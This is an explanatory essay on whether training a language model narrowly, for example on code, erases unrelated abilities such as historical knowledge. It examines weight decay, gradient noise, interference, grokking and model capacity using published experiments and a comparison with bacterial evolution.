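# Does optimising an AI model for one capability remove its unrelated capabilities?

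## What is the claim, and what does testing it require?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies usually train one on a very broad body of text first, then train it further for particular work, such as writing software. The broad training gives the model abilities that the later work does not obviously require. A coding assistant, for example, can usually also name the emperor who followed Trajan or write a workable recipe for risotto. If its developer continues training it only on code, will it lose these other abilities?

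According to one argument, strong optimisation for one task removes a model's unrelated capabilities, because keeping them takes resources and the task does not need them. Testing this requires a careful definition of "capability". A capability is what a model can do on a class of tasks when someone prompts it suitably or trains it lightly, which may be much more than it does by default. A capability is unrelated to a task if having it does not improve performance on that task. Knowledge of Roman history is probably unrelated to coding in this sense, but that has to be tested.

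### How training changes a model

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that it uses to turn input text into a prediction through a long series of multiplications and additions. The prediction is a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The loss is a single number that measures how bad the predictions were. For next-token prediction it is usually −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so the loss is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* nears zero.

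Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight, the training program works out the slope, meaning how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

The program repeats this over many batches of text. The rule does not penalise an ability for taking up room in the model. Any such penalty has to come from elsewhere, for example from weight decay (which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step) or from a developer's decision to make the model smaller.

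Pretraining is the first round of training, on a very large and broad dataset, and fine-tuning is later training on a narrower one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), it produces its own attempts, and training strengthens those that score well. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, used both on Nemotron-3-Nano, a general model from the chip company NVIDIA. For SFT, they trained it three times over on 1.2 million worked solutions written by a stronger model. This raised its single-attempt score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, from 130 to 280 out of 600. For RL, the model then made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems per training step. Each attempt earned a reward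 of 1 if its program got full marks when run, and 0 otherwise. RL raised the score to 291. The main tests were all programming problems, so these gains don't show whether Nano's unrelated abilities, such as writing recipes, changed.

### Four premises

The argument that such training removes unrelated abilities needs four premises:

1. The ability takes up resources.
2. Those resources are scarce.
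3. Training, or compression after training, responds to the cost.
4. The ability shares no machinery with the task.

Optimising a model for code would remove its knowledge of Roman history only if the model had no spare capacity and the two capabilities used separate machinery. A model with spare capacity could keep the history indefinitely without affecting its code. If the machinery that tracks who did what in a history also tracks variables in a program, removing it would make the code worse too.

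Each part of the claim needs different evidence. To test whether an ability takes up resources, researchers can measure how much a model of a given size stores and how much of that capacity a further body of facts uses. They can test whether capacity is scarce by comparing models of different sizes. If adding history to the training data makes a small model worse at code but doesn't harm a large one, only the small model was short of capacity. To find out whether training responds to the resources an ability uses, researchers can analyse the update rule, then measure the same model before and after training under weaker and stronger pressure. It is harder to test whether abilities share machinery. Researchers can train a model on code and see which other abilities improve, or delete the parts that code does not use and see which other abilities suffer, as Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark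 do in their work on narrow AI.

If a model got worse at Roman history after training on code, that would not by itself confirm the argument, because interference could also cause the drop. Interference happens when two abilities use the same weights for different purposes and an update that helps one damages the other. This can happen even when the model has plenty of capacity, whereas the four premises attribute the loss to economising on limited capacity. The remedies also differ, since a larger model relieves a shortage of capacity, while mixing some history back into the training data protects against interference even in a model with capacity to spare.

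### The case for specialisation

The clearest version of the argument is in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each focused on its own task, rather than assuming it must arrive as a single all-purpose agent. On this view, optimising a system for one task constrains it, much as designing a car for racing limits how many passengers it can carry. Drexler writes, "Because off-task capabilities are costly, they will be excluded by cost-sensitive optimization."

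The claim depends on the term "cost-sensitive". Drexler means objectives that penalise resource use and off-task effects, and notes that developers could set the penalty above the real economic cost in order to shape the system. Without some penalty, there is no basis for the premise that training responds to resource use or off-task effects. The report's examples are an efficient translation system that will never plan a vehicle's path and a vision system that can't prove theorems. But these systems were built for one task from the start, so the translator never had route planning to lose. The report also grants that extensive world knowledge can improve translation, which makes it much less clear what counts as off-task for a translator.

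Beren Millidge's *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023) makes a more general argument from the design of agents. A fully flexible agent keeps its model of the world separate from its goals, so that a designer can swap one goal for another. To be this flexible, it must learn and keep information that is useless for its present goal but might matter for another. An agent that learns everything from a single reward learns only what that reward requires. This takes fewer resources, but the other information cannot be recovered later because the agent never learned it. Millidge treats specialisation and generality as two ends of a trade-off curve and says that the important question is how steep the curve is. That seems right, but the argument does not show how steep it is. The argument also, again, describes an agent that begins with nothing and learns one thing, whereas a coding assistant begins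 with broad pretraining.

Ben Garfinkel argues that specialised systems often outperform general ones because designers can push harder on a single function. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith repeats Garfinkel's example of the iPhone, whose torch, camera and speakers are all worse than the best separate ones. The example fits the premises well because space inside a phone is scarce. Carlsmith also lists reasons to favour general systems. People still choose to carry the phone, and separate devices cost more to make and store. Specialised systems are also harder to coordinate and cope badly when the task changes. For some jobs, such as designing a good railway system, there may be too little data to train on the job alone, so a system would need broad training.

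Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a more recent case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a position paper co-authored by Yann LeCun. They argue that a system with finite capacity does better by using it on fewer tasks, and that tasks trained together can pull the weights in conflicting directions. Their main example is AlphaFold, a system built to predict the shapes of proteins. They also rely on the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single learning method is best for every problem. I would not put much weight on that here, because the theorem covers all possible problems and gives no estimate of how much worse a model gets at coding if it also learns recipes. They also accept that training on several tasks helps when the tasks share structure, and that a general system might match a specialist by routing each input to a specialised part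 of itself. Such a model could excel at code and keep its knowledge of Roman history in another part.

### The success of general systems

In language and code, at least, general models have mostly beaten specialised ones in recent results. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (OpenAI, 2025) compares two models. The specialist, o1-ioi, was a version of the general model o1 with extra RL on programming and a hand-built procedure for choosing which answers to submit. The other, o3, was a later general model with no such procedure. On the contest site CodeForces, o1 had a rating of 1673, o1-ioi reached 2214 and o3 reached 2724. On the problems of the 2024 IOI, o1-ioi scored 213 points and o3 about 396, with the gold medal at roughly 360. Specialising improved o1, but o3 did better still. However, o3 had also had far more RL, so the comparison can't separate the effect of general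 training from the effect of more training.

Ficek and colleagues found the same pattern. Fine-tuning on code raised their largest model's score on single attempts at the 2025 IOI from 45.5% to 50.7% of the marks, while GLM 5.2, a general model, scored 66.0%. But a version of the large model tailored to the 2026 contest, combined with a procedure for generating and refining answers, scored 535.4 out of 600, ahead of the best human contestant's 498.27. Specialisation clearly helps when a whole system is judged on a single contest.

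Some comparisons in medicine are closer to fair. In *Evaluation of Medical Vision Language Models HuluMed and MedGemma* (2026), ChatGPT scored 72.5% and Claude 62.1% on a test using images of wounds, ahead of the specialised medical models. ChatGPT and Claude are much larger systems, so their lead is weak evidence about breadth. Neither version of the medical model MedGemma did better than Gemma 3, its non-medical counterpart, which is stronger evidence. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) found that most specialists beat their general counterparts only in parts of their own field. After the same further training, general models had a small edge of 0.05 on unfamiliar kinds of scan, but the 95% interval, from −0.01 to 0.11, is compatible with no edge.

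These results do not refute the four premises. A general model may win because it is bigger and better trained, yet still perform somewhat worse than it would without its knowledge of recipes. But the supposed superiority of specialists can no longer serve as evidence that breadth must reduce performance. Drexler conceded part of this four years after the report, writing in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years* that "Generality facilitates specialization." The report had envisaged specialised systems for specialised services, but instead one general technology was translating, summarising and writing code.

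*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the change through costs. Suppose that automating any one task from scratch costs $1 trillion, whereas building a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. One task costs the same either way, but ten cost $10 trillion from scratch and $1.009 trillion with a general model. The figures are invented, but pretraining followed by fine-tuning has the same structure. On this account, the remaining reason to specialise is that general models cost more to run, so developers will want to compress a model once they have adapted it to a task.

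### Three budgets

The effects of scarcity depend on which resource is short. Drexler mentions model capacity, training time and execution cost together, but they behave differently enough that a finding about one may not apply to another.

Model size, the number of weights, limits how much a model can store. Training time covers computation and data, and a page about Trajan takes the place of a page of code. Running the model also takes computation for each answer, but this need not rise in proportion to size. The larger Nemotron model that Ficek and colleagues used is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many sub-networks of which only a few run at a time. It has 550 billion weights but uses only 55 billion for each token. Roman history stored in experts that are seldom used for code would take up some of the model's weights but add almost nothing to the computation needed to run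 it on code.

The budgets also take effect at different times. Too little training time can keep an ability from forming, because the model sees too few examples to learn it. Limited size matters during training, and again if the developer later shrinks the model. The cost of running the model doesn't affect ordinary weight updates, but it can lead developers to delete parts of the model after training or train a smaller one to copy it. This cost is also the main motive behind proposals for a "cognitive core", a small model that reasons well and looks most facts up.

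### Three ways for an ability to be missing

Suppose a coding assistant fails a quiz on Roman emperors. It may never have learned the material, because its training data or its capacity went to other things. The ability may be suppressed, meaning that it no longer shows in the answers but its internal basis survives and a small intervention restores it. Or the ability may be erased, meaning that the basis is gone and recovering it takes about as much training as learning it anew. The usual term for a measured drop in performance on earlier tasks after new training is "forgetting", which covers both suppression and erasure.

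To check whether the model ever learned the material, testers give the same quiz to a copy saved before the code training. If that copy fails too, even with good prompts and a little training, the code training removed nothing. If it passes, they try to recover the ability in the later model, first with better prompts or a few worked examples, and then with brief retraining. They compare *N*(back), the number of training examples the coding assistant needs to reach a given score, with *N*(new), the number needed by a comparable model that never learned any Roman history. A ratio *N*(back)/*N*(new) near zero points to suppression, and a ratio near one to erasure. Values in between should be expected, since part of an ability can survive. The quiz should also cover emperors who do not appear in the retraining examples, because retraining may simply teach the answers again, while facts that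 return without being in the examples must already have been in the weights.

Examining a model's components can help distinguish a suppressed capability from an erased one. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) compared UltraMedical, a medically fine-tuned model, with a general model of the same Llama-3.1-8B family. The medical model did worse on two tests of jargon and was overconfident about medical terms. The component analysis found that fine-tuning had put too much emphasis on certain parts that respond to jargon, but found no reorganisation of what the model had stored. That resembles suppression more than erasure, although it doesn't show how hard it would be to recover the lost performance.

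The recovery test can show that the basis of a capability survived more easily than it can show erasure. If a handful of examples restores a lost capability, its basis had survived. If the capability doesn't return, it may have been erased, or the prompts may have been poorly chosen, or the retraining may have stopped too early. A report of erasure therefore has to include how hard the experimenters tried to recover the capability.

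## What happens to abilities that the training task never uses?

Gradient descent changes a weight only if changing it would affect the training loss, so training leaves an ability intact if it depends entirely on weights that don't affect the task. In principle, a coding assistant could train on code forever without forgetting the emperors it had learned about. In practice, abilities do fade, and two of the reasons are visible in a very small model.

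### A model with two weights

Suppose that a model has only two weights, w₁ and w₂. Its code depends on w₁ and its Roman history on w₂. The developer trains it on code alone, with the loss

L = ½(w₁ − 1)²

so the code is perfect when w₁ is 1. The slope for w₁ is w₁ − 1. The slope for w₂ is zero, because w₂ does not appear in the formula. At each step w₁ covers a fraction η of its remaining distance to 1, where η is the step size (or learning rate), while w₂ keeps exactly the value it had.

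Weight decay changes this, because it multiplies every weight by (1 − ηλ) at each step, where λ sets its strength. After T steps, what remains of w₂ is

(1 − ηλ)^T ≈ e^(−ηλT)

of its starting value. With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.1, 10,000 steps remove about 1% of w₂. With η = 0.0001 and the same λ, 100,000 steps remove about 63%. Weight decay shrinks w₁ as well, but there the gradient pushes back, and the two forces balance at w₁ = 1/(1 + λ), or about 0.91. So weight decay wears away whatever training does not renew.

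This is a much weaker pressure than the "cost-sensitive" optimisation that Drexler had in mind. Its rate is the same for every weight, regardless of the size of the ability or whether the model is short of space. Developers can add sharper penalties, such as the group lasso, which pushes whole blocks of weights to exactly zero. The effect of a 63% reduction on an ability in a real network is also hard to predict. A signal passing through three layers, each shrunk to 37%, would fall to about 5% of its original strength, but most language models rescale their internal signals at every layer, which would undo much of a uniform shrinkage.

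Suppose the history answers also depend on w₁ and are right when w₁ + w₂ = 1, and that pretraining left w₁ at 0 and w₂ at 1. Training on code raises w₁ to 1, so the sum becomes 2 and the history answers become wrong, even though w₂ hasn't changed. This interference takes on the order of 1/η steps, while weight decay takes on the order of 1/(ηλ), so with λ = 0.1 interference happens about ten times sooner. Both abilities would be perfect with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, and gradient descent would find those values if the developer mixed some history into the training data. Sharing a weight can also protect an ability. If the history answers had needed w₁ to be 1, training on code would have improved them and then kept weight decay from degrading them.

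### Fast suppression and slow drift

The example leaves out noise. Real training estimates each slope from a small batch of examples, so some batches push a weight up and others push it down even when its average slope is zero. These pushes mostly cancel, but over many steps the weight wanders from its starting value. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how this wandering affects an unused ability.

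Luo and colleagues used an artificial language in which they knew every rule. Each sentence starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with a pair of symbols, further rules replace each of those with another pair, and after four levels there are 16 tokens. There are 24 symbols, and in the main experiment each symbol has six possible pairs at every level, which work like synonyms. No pair belongs to two symbols, so a sentence has only one correct reading. Luo and colleagues trained a model of 12.6 million weights on this language for a million steps. They then deleted three of the six pairs for every symbol and continued training on sentences that used only the other three. The new data contained no new rules, the loss did not specifically penalise the deleted rules, and the main runs had no weight decay.

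The researchers tested whether the model still used the deleted rules by having it write sentences and counting how often those rules appeared. They tested whether it could still read the rules by swapping one part of a sentence for a deleted synonym and comparing the model's internal activations before and after. A similarity near 1 means that the model treats the two versions as the same. They also fitted a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a hidden symbol from the activations, on sentences with only kept rules and tested it on sentences with deleted ones. Finally, they measured how well the model predicted a permitted last token when the preceding text contained deleted rules.

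The share of deleted rules in the model's own sentences fell quickly from one half to almost zero. The internal similarity stayed close to 1 and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training. Until then, the model still predicted almost as well as possible from text that contained deleted rules, so fine-tuning had clearly suppressed the rules in its writing without removing its ability to read them.

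The output changes quickly, despite the zero-gradient argument, because a model's probabilities for the next token have to add up to 1. Training that raises the probability of the kept continuations therefore lowers that of the deleted ones, even if the abilities share nothing except an output. Luo and colleagues estimate the strength of this effect from the difference between the old and new probabilities, and it is weaker for rules higher up in the sentence's structure. With *k* rules kept per symbol, they expect suppression at level ℓ to take a time proportional to k^(ℓ/2), so when three rules remain, each level should take about 1.7 times as long as the one below. The measured curves fit this prediction, but the derivation is only sound for the lowest level, and they leave open why the prediction fits at higher levels.

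### Evidence for accumulated noise

The strongest evidence about the slow loss comes from changing the step size. Adam, the optimiser that Luo and colleagues used, rescales each update so that its size is roughly η however steep the slope is. If a weight's updates all point the same way, it moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If they point up and down at random, it moves only about η√t, as in any random walk. The number of steps needed to cover a distance *d* is therefore

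- d/η under a steady push
- (d/η)² under random noise

If the step size is cut to a tenth, a change driven by a steady gradient should take 10 times as many steps, and one driven by random noise should take 100 times as many. Luo and colleagues tried step sizes (η) of 0.00003, 0.0001 and 0.0003. The curves for the model's output lined up when plotted against t × η, where t is the number of training steps, but the curves for its internal representations lined up only against t × η². Later in training, the distance of the weights from their pretrained values also grew with the square root of time, as expected from noise. If a steady gradient had worked against the deleted rules, the curves for the internal representations would have lined up against t × η too.

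Another possibility was that continually pushing down the scores of wrong tokens eventually damages the representations behind them. The researchers tested this by changing the loss so that a wrong token no longer counted once its score was far enough below the highest one. The share of deleted rules in the output then stopped falling, but the representations decayed along the same curve as before.

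When weight decay was strong enough to act before the noise did, the representations disappeared sooner, after roughly 1/(ηλ) steps, the same timescale as for w₂ in the two-weight model. Weaker decay made little difference. Luo and colleagues also tried moving each weight a small fraction of the way back towards its pretrained value at every step. A weak pull delayed the disappearance, and a strong one kept the deleted rules readable for the whole run. Neither weight decay nor this pull changed how fast the model stopped writing the deleted rules. It seems that a developer can change a model's behaviour while keeping the representations behind the old behaviour intact, and that whether they survive a long run depends on settings chosen for other reasons.

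They also retrained the model on the full language from different points in the fine-tuning. In the period between the two kinds of loss, it relearned the rules at the upper three levels much faster than a new model learned them, but this advantage later disappeared. From the last point tested, it relearned the rules at the lower three levels more slowly than a new model (*N*(back)/*N*(new) was greater than one). This comes from a single run, but it complicates the recovery test. Relearning time began to rise while the probe could still read the deleted rules almost perfectly, because further fine-tuning kept making those rules less probable and retraining had to undo that first. A slow recovery can therefore result from deep suppression as well as from erasure. Prompting did not make the model use the deleted rules again. When the first half of a sentence contained them, the model parsed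 it correctly but completed the sentence with kept rules.

### English and French

Luo and colleagues tested whether the same happens with real text by training a model of about 34 million weights on documents that mixed English and French sentences, then fine-tuning it on English alone. French almost disappeared from the model's output well before step 100 of fine-tuning. To track whether the model could still encode French internally, they compared its activations for a normal sentence with its activations for the same words in scrambled order. If a model can no longer encode the sentence's meaning, the two sets of activations will be similar, and this began to happen for French only after about step 100.

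They then took copies of the model at steps 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 and trained each on both languages again. The copy from step 100 recovered its French almost at once. The later copies needed nearly as much training as a model that had only ever learned English. Both learned French faster than a blank model, presumably because the two languages have a lot in common. So French was suppressed at step 100 and almost erased by step 1,000. Each step used about 33,000 tokens, so almost erasing French took roughly 33 million tokens of English, about 1% of the amount used in pretraining. A version of the experiment with English and Turkish gave similar results.

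That is a much shorter grace period than in the artificial language, and the causes may be different. Weight decay is an unlikely cause, because at the step size used here and λ = 0.1 it would take about 170,000 steps, and the pattern was much the same in models trained without it. Noise is possible, but Luo and colleagues report the comparison of step sizes only for the artificial language. Interference seems at least as likely. English and French probably share many weights, and the model's English was still improving, so the average gradient on those weights may not have been zero.

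The grammar experiment was designed to keep this kind of interference small, since fine-tuning only narrowed what the model already knew. When Luo and colleagues replaced the rules at one level with new ones, the model had to relearn that level and those above it, one after another. Training a general model on code is likely to involve both narrowing and relearning, because code is partly familiar to the model and partly new.

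The models were also small. Luo and colleagues did fine-tune two larger ones, versions of the code model Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, to use a single style of indentation or string formatting, but the gap between the two kinds of loss appeared only in some cases. All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how quickly RL would produce either kind of loss. Other researchers have found that larger models can often recover abilities that fine-tuning seemed to remove. A plausible explanation, based on these experiments, is that ordinary fine-tuning may stop somewhere between the two timescales.

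### Forgetting during pretraining

Weight decay also acts during pretraining, which has many more steps. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) treats a model's final weights as the sum of all its past updates, each shrunk by every later decay step. The shrinkage is the same product as for w₂, except that η changes over the run. By this calculation, the updates from the first 40% of training contribute almost nothing to the final weights of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights. The same holds for the first 10% of training for Meta's Llama 3 405B, if λ was 0.1.

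These models did not lose the grammar and general knowledge they learned early. Predicting broad training data keeps using those abilities, so later updates renew them, as the gradient renews w₁. A model can lose anything that is not useful for predicting the later data. Bordt and colleagues tested this with answers to benchmark questions. They inserted each question four times into the training data of a partly trained OLMo-7B, which raised its accuracy on those benchmarks by an average of 17 percentage points. Continuing with ordinary data for 13% of the remaining training removed 87% of the gain.

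In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, stronger weight decay made a model with 124 million weights forget memorised answers faster, but it was not the main cause of the forgetting. At all four decay strengths they compared, the model forgot faster than the shrinking of its weights alone would predict, and it also forgot with no weight decay at all. Fresh data contributed to the forgetting, since the model kept some of its advantage on memorised answers when it trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens. Much of the forgetting must therefore come from the later updates themselves, through interference, noise or both. An ability such as translation may be much harder to dislodge than memorised answers, because it draws on patterns that recur across a great many texts.

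### When a cheaper mechanism can do the same job

Weight decay shrinks abilities that do nothing for the task. When two mechanisms both do the task, it can also favour the one that needs smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) based an explanation of grokking on this effect in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then starts to get the new ones right after much further training.

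Their main task was addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum of two numbers by 113. On their account, two circuits, or internal mechanisms, compete inside the network. One memorises the examples and forms quickly, while the other computes the answer for any pair of numbers and forms more slowly. A circuit is more efficient if it gives equally confident answers with a smaller parameter norm (a measure of the overall size of the weights). The memorising circuit needs larger weights as examples are added to the training set, but the general one does not, so there should be a critical dataset size above which the general circuit is more efficient and below which the memorising circuit is.

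Varma and colleagues used this to predict an effect they call ungrokking. They took a network that had learned addition perfectly and kept training it on only a subset of the same examples. When the subset was small enough, accuracy on the other sums dropped to nearly zero, even though every example in the subset was consistent with the general method. The strength of the weight decay did not affect the final accuracy. The theory also predicts this, because the strength affects how fast the change happens but not which circuit is more efficient.

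In ungrokking, training does penalise an ability for the resources it uses, as the third premise of the argument for specialisation requires. But the penalty is on the size of the weights and has nothing to do with a shortage of storage. The general circuit was also replaced by another that handled the remaining examples equally well. Training on code doesn't use a model's knowledge of Roman history, so there is nothing for a mechanism with smaller weights to take over. If ungrokking happens in language models, it is more likely to affect skills close to the task. For instance, a model trained for a long time on a small set of programming problems might replace a general method with memorised solutions.

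The evidence for this theory is mixed. Varma and colleagues pointed out that networks can grok without weight decay, and suggested that gradient descent alone may have a similar effect. *When Data Falls Short* (2025) reports networks that learned modular arithmetic without weight decay while the norm of their weights rose throughout. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that training favours general solutions because their weights are smaller. *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) offers a different explanation of why weight decay helps. A network that already gets its training examples right can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its outputs, until rounding errors stop it learning. Weight decay limits this scaling.

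There is less doubt that weight decay affects how quickly a network generalises. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports a fit to 297 runs in which the time to generalise falls as λ^(−0.64), so doubling the weight decay λ shortens it by about a third. This result is consistent with more than one of the explanations. There is little evidence from language models. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) reports that simplified language models also have a critical amount of data, and that larger models need more, but enlarging the model and the dataset together proved very difficult. Varma and colleagues also note that efficiency is harder to define in a realistic model, where many circuits contribute to each prediction. For now, circuit efficiency is a good partial explanation for small arithmetic networks trained with weight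 decay, but it is still a conjecture for large language models.

### Unused functions in bacteria

Biologists have had a similar argument about why organisms lose functions they do not use. Since 1988, Richard Lenski's long-term experiment has kept 12 populations of the bacterium *E. coli* on glucose as their only usable food. In 2000, Vaughn Cooper and Lenski found that after 20,000 generations the populations had become worse at respiring on many other foods. The losses were similar across populations and came early, when adaptation to glucose was fastest, so Cooper and Lenski concluded that they were mostly trade-offs, in which mutations that helped with glucose did harm elsewhere. The rival explanation was that random mutations had built up in genes that no longer mattered. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives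 Limited Evolution*, measured growth directly. The respiration test had shown a decline even on glucose, where the bacteria had clearly improved. They found that at 20,000 generations, growth on other foods had risen in 165 cases and fallen in 99. By 50,000 generations it had risen in 119 and fallen in 167, with the losses concentrated in populations whose mutation rate had increased about a hundredfold. Cooper (2014), in *The Origins of Specialization*, accepted that these later losses came from an absence of selection but maintained that trade-offs had played some part. Some unused functions did not decay. Grant, Maddamsetti and Lenski, in *Maintenance of Metabolic Plasticity Despite Relaxed Selection in a Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, found that the bacteria could still grow without oxygen after 50,000 generations in its presence, perhaps because growth with and without oxygen relies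 on many of the same genes.

The comparison with gradient descent works fairly well for the causes of loss. A trade-off resembles interference, since in both a change that helps one function damages another. The build-up of random mutations resembles noisy drift, because neither is corrected and both are faster when each generation or training step brings more random change. Growth without oxygen looks like an ability that a model keeps because it shares weights with the training task.

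The comparison with bacteria holds up less well for the process itself. Mutations occur in genes whether or not the organism uses them, whereas a weight that affects none of the training examples gets no update from the gradient. Gradient noise can therefore affect an unused ability only through weights that still influence the model's output on the training data. Natural selection also acts on millions of living cells and removes many harmful mutations, while a training run normally follows a single model. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero, and bacteria have no obvious equivalent for genes. The speeds are not comparable either. Most of the bacteria kept most of their unused functions for tens of thousands of generations, but the small bilingual model had lost nearly all the benefit of its French within 1,000 steps.

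## Does a small model have to give up what its task does not need?

The bilingual model that lost its French had only about 34 million weights, so it may have been short of capacity as well as subject to interference and noise. Changing the step size or the weight decay would not fix a lack of capacity.

### How much a model can store

Capacity is how much information a model of a given size can store. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives current estimates of 2 to 4 bits per weight. The lower estimate comes from Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who trained models on invented biographies. Invented facts make storage easy to measure because a model can't infer them from anything else. If each person's birthplace is chosen at random from 256 cities, storing it takes log₂ 256 = 8 bits, so a model with a billion weights could hold 250 million such facts at 2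 bits per weight. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) notes that N weights of b bits each can hold at most bN bits. For 16-bit weights, this theoretical limit is eight times the lower estimate.

By this measure, Roman history takes up very little of a large model's capacity. Five 8-bit facts about each of 10,000 Romans come to 400,000 bits, which is 0.02% of the capacity of a model with a billion weights but more than 3% for a model with 6 million. This counts only memorised facts, which compressed models tend to lose before they lose reasoning. It is much harder to estimate how many bits a skill takes, such as writing a workable recipe.

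### Which abilities a full model keeps

In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) worked out which abilities a model should keep when it has no room for all of them. They used a very simple linear model that compresses each input into N numbers, where N is the model's width, and must then solve one of several tasks using only those numbers. Each task depends on a separate set of input features, and each feature takes up one unit of width.

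A feature's importance is the amount by which the loss on its task falls when the model has it. The training loss counts each task in proportion to how often it appears, so the value of a feature to the model as a whole is

utility = the task's share of the training data × the feature's importance to the task

Huang and colleagues proved that a model of width N reaches its lowest possible loss by keeping the N features with the highest utility. Every feature takes up the same amount of width, so each unit of width is best used to store the most useful feature still missing. They also had to rule out gains from storing blends of several features, which they did with a standard result about matrices.

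Suppose there are two tasks, and the *j*th feature of each has importance 1/*j*², so the first three have importance 1, 1/4 and 1/9. If the common task makes up 92% of the data, its first four features have utilities of 0.92, 0.23, 0.102 and 0.058. The rare task makes up the other 8%, so its first feature has a utility of 0.08. The table shows which feature each extra unit of width adds, both for this split and for one where the rare task makes up 4% of the data.

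| Width | Feature added (92% and 8%) | Feature added (96% and 4%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | common, first (0.92) | common, first (0.96) |
| 2 | common, second (0.23) | common, second (0.24) |
| 3 | common, third (0.102) | common, third (0.107) |
| 4 | rare, first (0.08) | common, fourth (0.06) |
| 5 | common, fourth (0.058) | rare, first (0.04) |

With 8% of the data, the rare task gets nothing until the width reaches 4. With 4%, it has to wait until width 5.

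A model of width 3 could still learn something about the rare task. If each task has infinitely many features, its total importance is about 1.645, and the rare task's first feature accounts for 61% of that task's total. To make room for this feature, the model would have to drop its third common feature, which would reduce its share of the common task from 83% to 76%. That would be a good trade for many purposes, but it would raise the training loss because the common task counts for 11.5 times as much.

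This supports the third premise of the argument for specialisation, that training responds to how much capacity an ability uses. Once the model has no spare capacity, the ordinary loss has much the same effect as a penalty for using capacity, because keeping a history feature means doing without a code feature, which makes the model's code worse.

In the same model, this pressure disappears when there is room for every feature the task needs. If a developer trains on code alone, none of the data is about history, so history features have no utility. The code features missing from a model too narrow to hold them all will eventually displace the history features. But if the model is wide enough, the gradient vanishes once it has learned the code, and any history it already had can stay.

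Huang and colleagues tested the theorem by training models of different widths on 32 tasks, and the loss on each task closely matched the prediction. They trained models of six of these widths for a million steps, ten times the usual length, but the models still did not learn the tasks they had previously failed to learn. A task's frequency did not always determine what a model learned first. When the tasks differed in complexity, a model sometimes learned an important feature of a rarer task before a minor feature of a more common one.

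The proof depends on the tasks sharing no features, which is unlikely to be true of real abilities. If code and history both use a feature that tracks who did what, that feature's utility is the sum of what it contributes to each. A rare ability that relies mostly on shared features could therefore survive in a fairly small model.

### Thresholds for learning facts

In the two-task example, the model picks up features one at a time, but when many facts are equally common, a model may learn almost none of them or most of them. Gu and colleagues found this when they trained models on ordinary web text mixed with invented biographies. A model with 70 million weights learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 25% of its training data or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million weights, given 1.28 million biographies, still learned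 almost none when they made up 30% of the data but got 80% of the facts right at 40%. Accuracy jumped similarly when the researchers fixed the mixture and made the model larger.

Gu and colleagues explain the jump by comparing training to packing a knapsack. Because the biographies are equally common, each bit of capacity used on them lowers the loss by the same amount. Web text gives diminishing returns because the model learns the most useful patterns first. A small model therefore does best by using all its capacity on web text. Beyond a certain size, extra capacity lowers the loss more when used on biographies, so it goes to them until the model knows them all.

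The theory also predicts how common a fact has to be before a model learns it. The threshold frequency should be proportional to

1 / M^(α + 1)

where M is the model's capacity and α measures how quickly the loss on web text falls as models grow. Gu and colleagues estimated α at 0.283, giving a predicted exponent of 1.283, and measured 1.152. With the measured exponent, a model twice as large can learn facts that are about 2.2 times as rare. In three families of published models, they also found that the larger members generally knew about less popular subjects.

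Longer training barely helped below the threshold. When biographies made up 20% of the data, the 70-million-weight model was trained on each one about 3,000 times and still recalled almost none. Discarding some biographies so that the rest appeared more often worked better. When Gu and colleagues kept 56% of the 1.28 million biographies, the 410-million-weight model went from recalling almost none of the full set to recalling about 40% of it. When they kept 62.5%, it again recalled almost none.

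The biographies are artificially uniform, and Gu and colleagues expect the jump to be less obvious in a real dataset, where some facts are more common or easier to learn than others. But they found a similar threshold for a simple skill, calculating the slope of a line between two points. So a small coding model might learn nothing from a little history in its training data, while a larger model could learn a good deal from the same mixture.

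### Learning a rare task and losing it again

The utility theorem describes the best solution for a given width, but not how training reaches it. Huang and colleagues found that small models start to learn a rare task each time it appears, but lose that progress before it appears again.

The simplest case is a model with one neuron and two tasks. The neuron points towards the common task's feature, and an example of the rare task turns it by a small angle θ towards the rare one. Each update for the common task then turns it back by a fixed fraction of the remaining angle. After G such updates, the angle is about

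θ × e^(−2ηG)

With a step size of η = 0.01, 100 common updates leave 14% of the original angle, and 1,000 leave almost none of it. Weight decay also produces an exponential decline, but interference causes this one.

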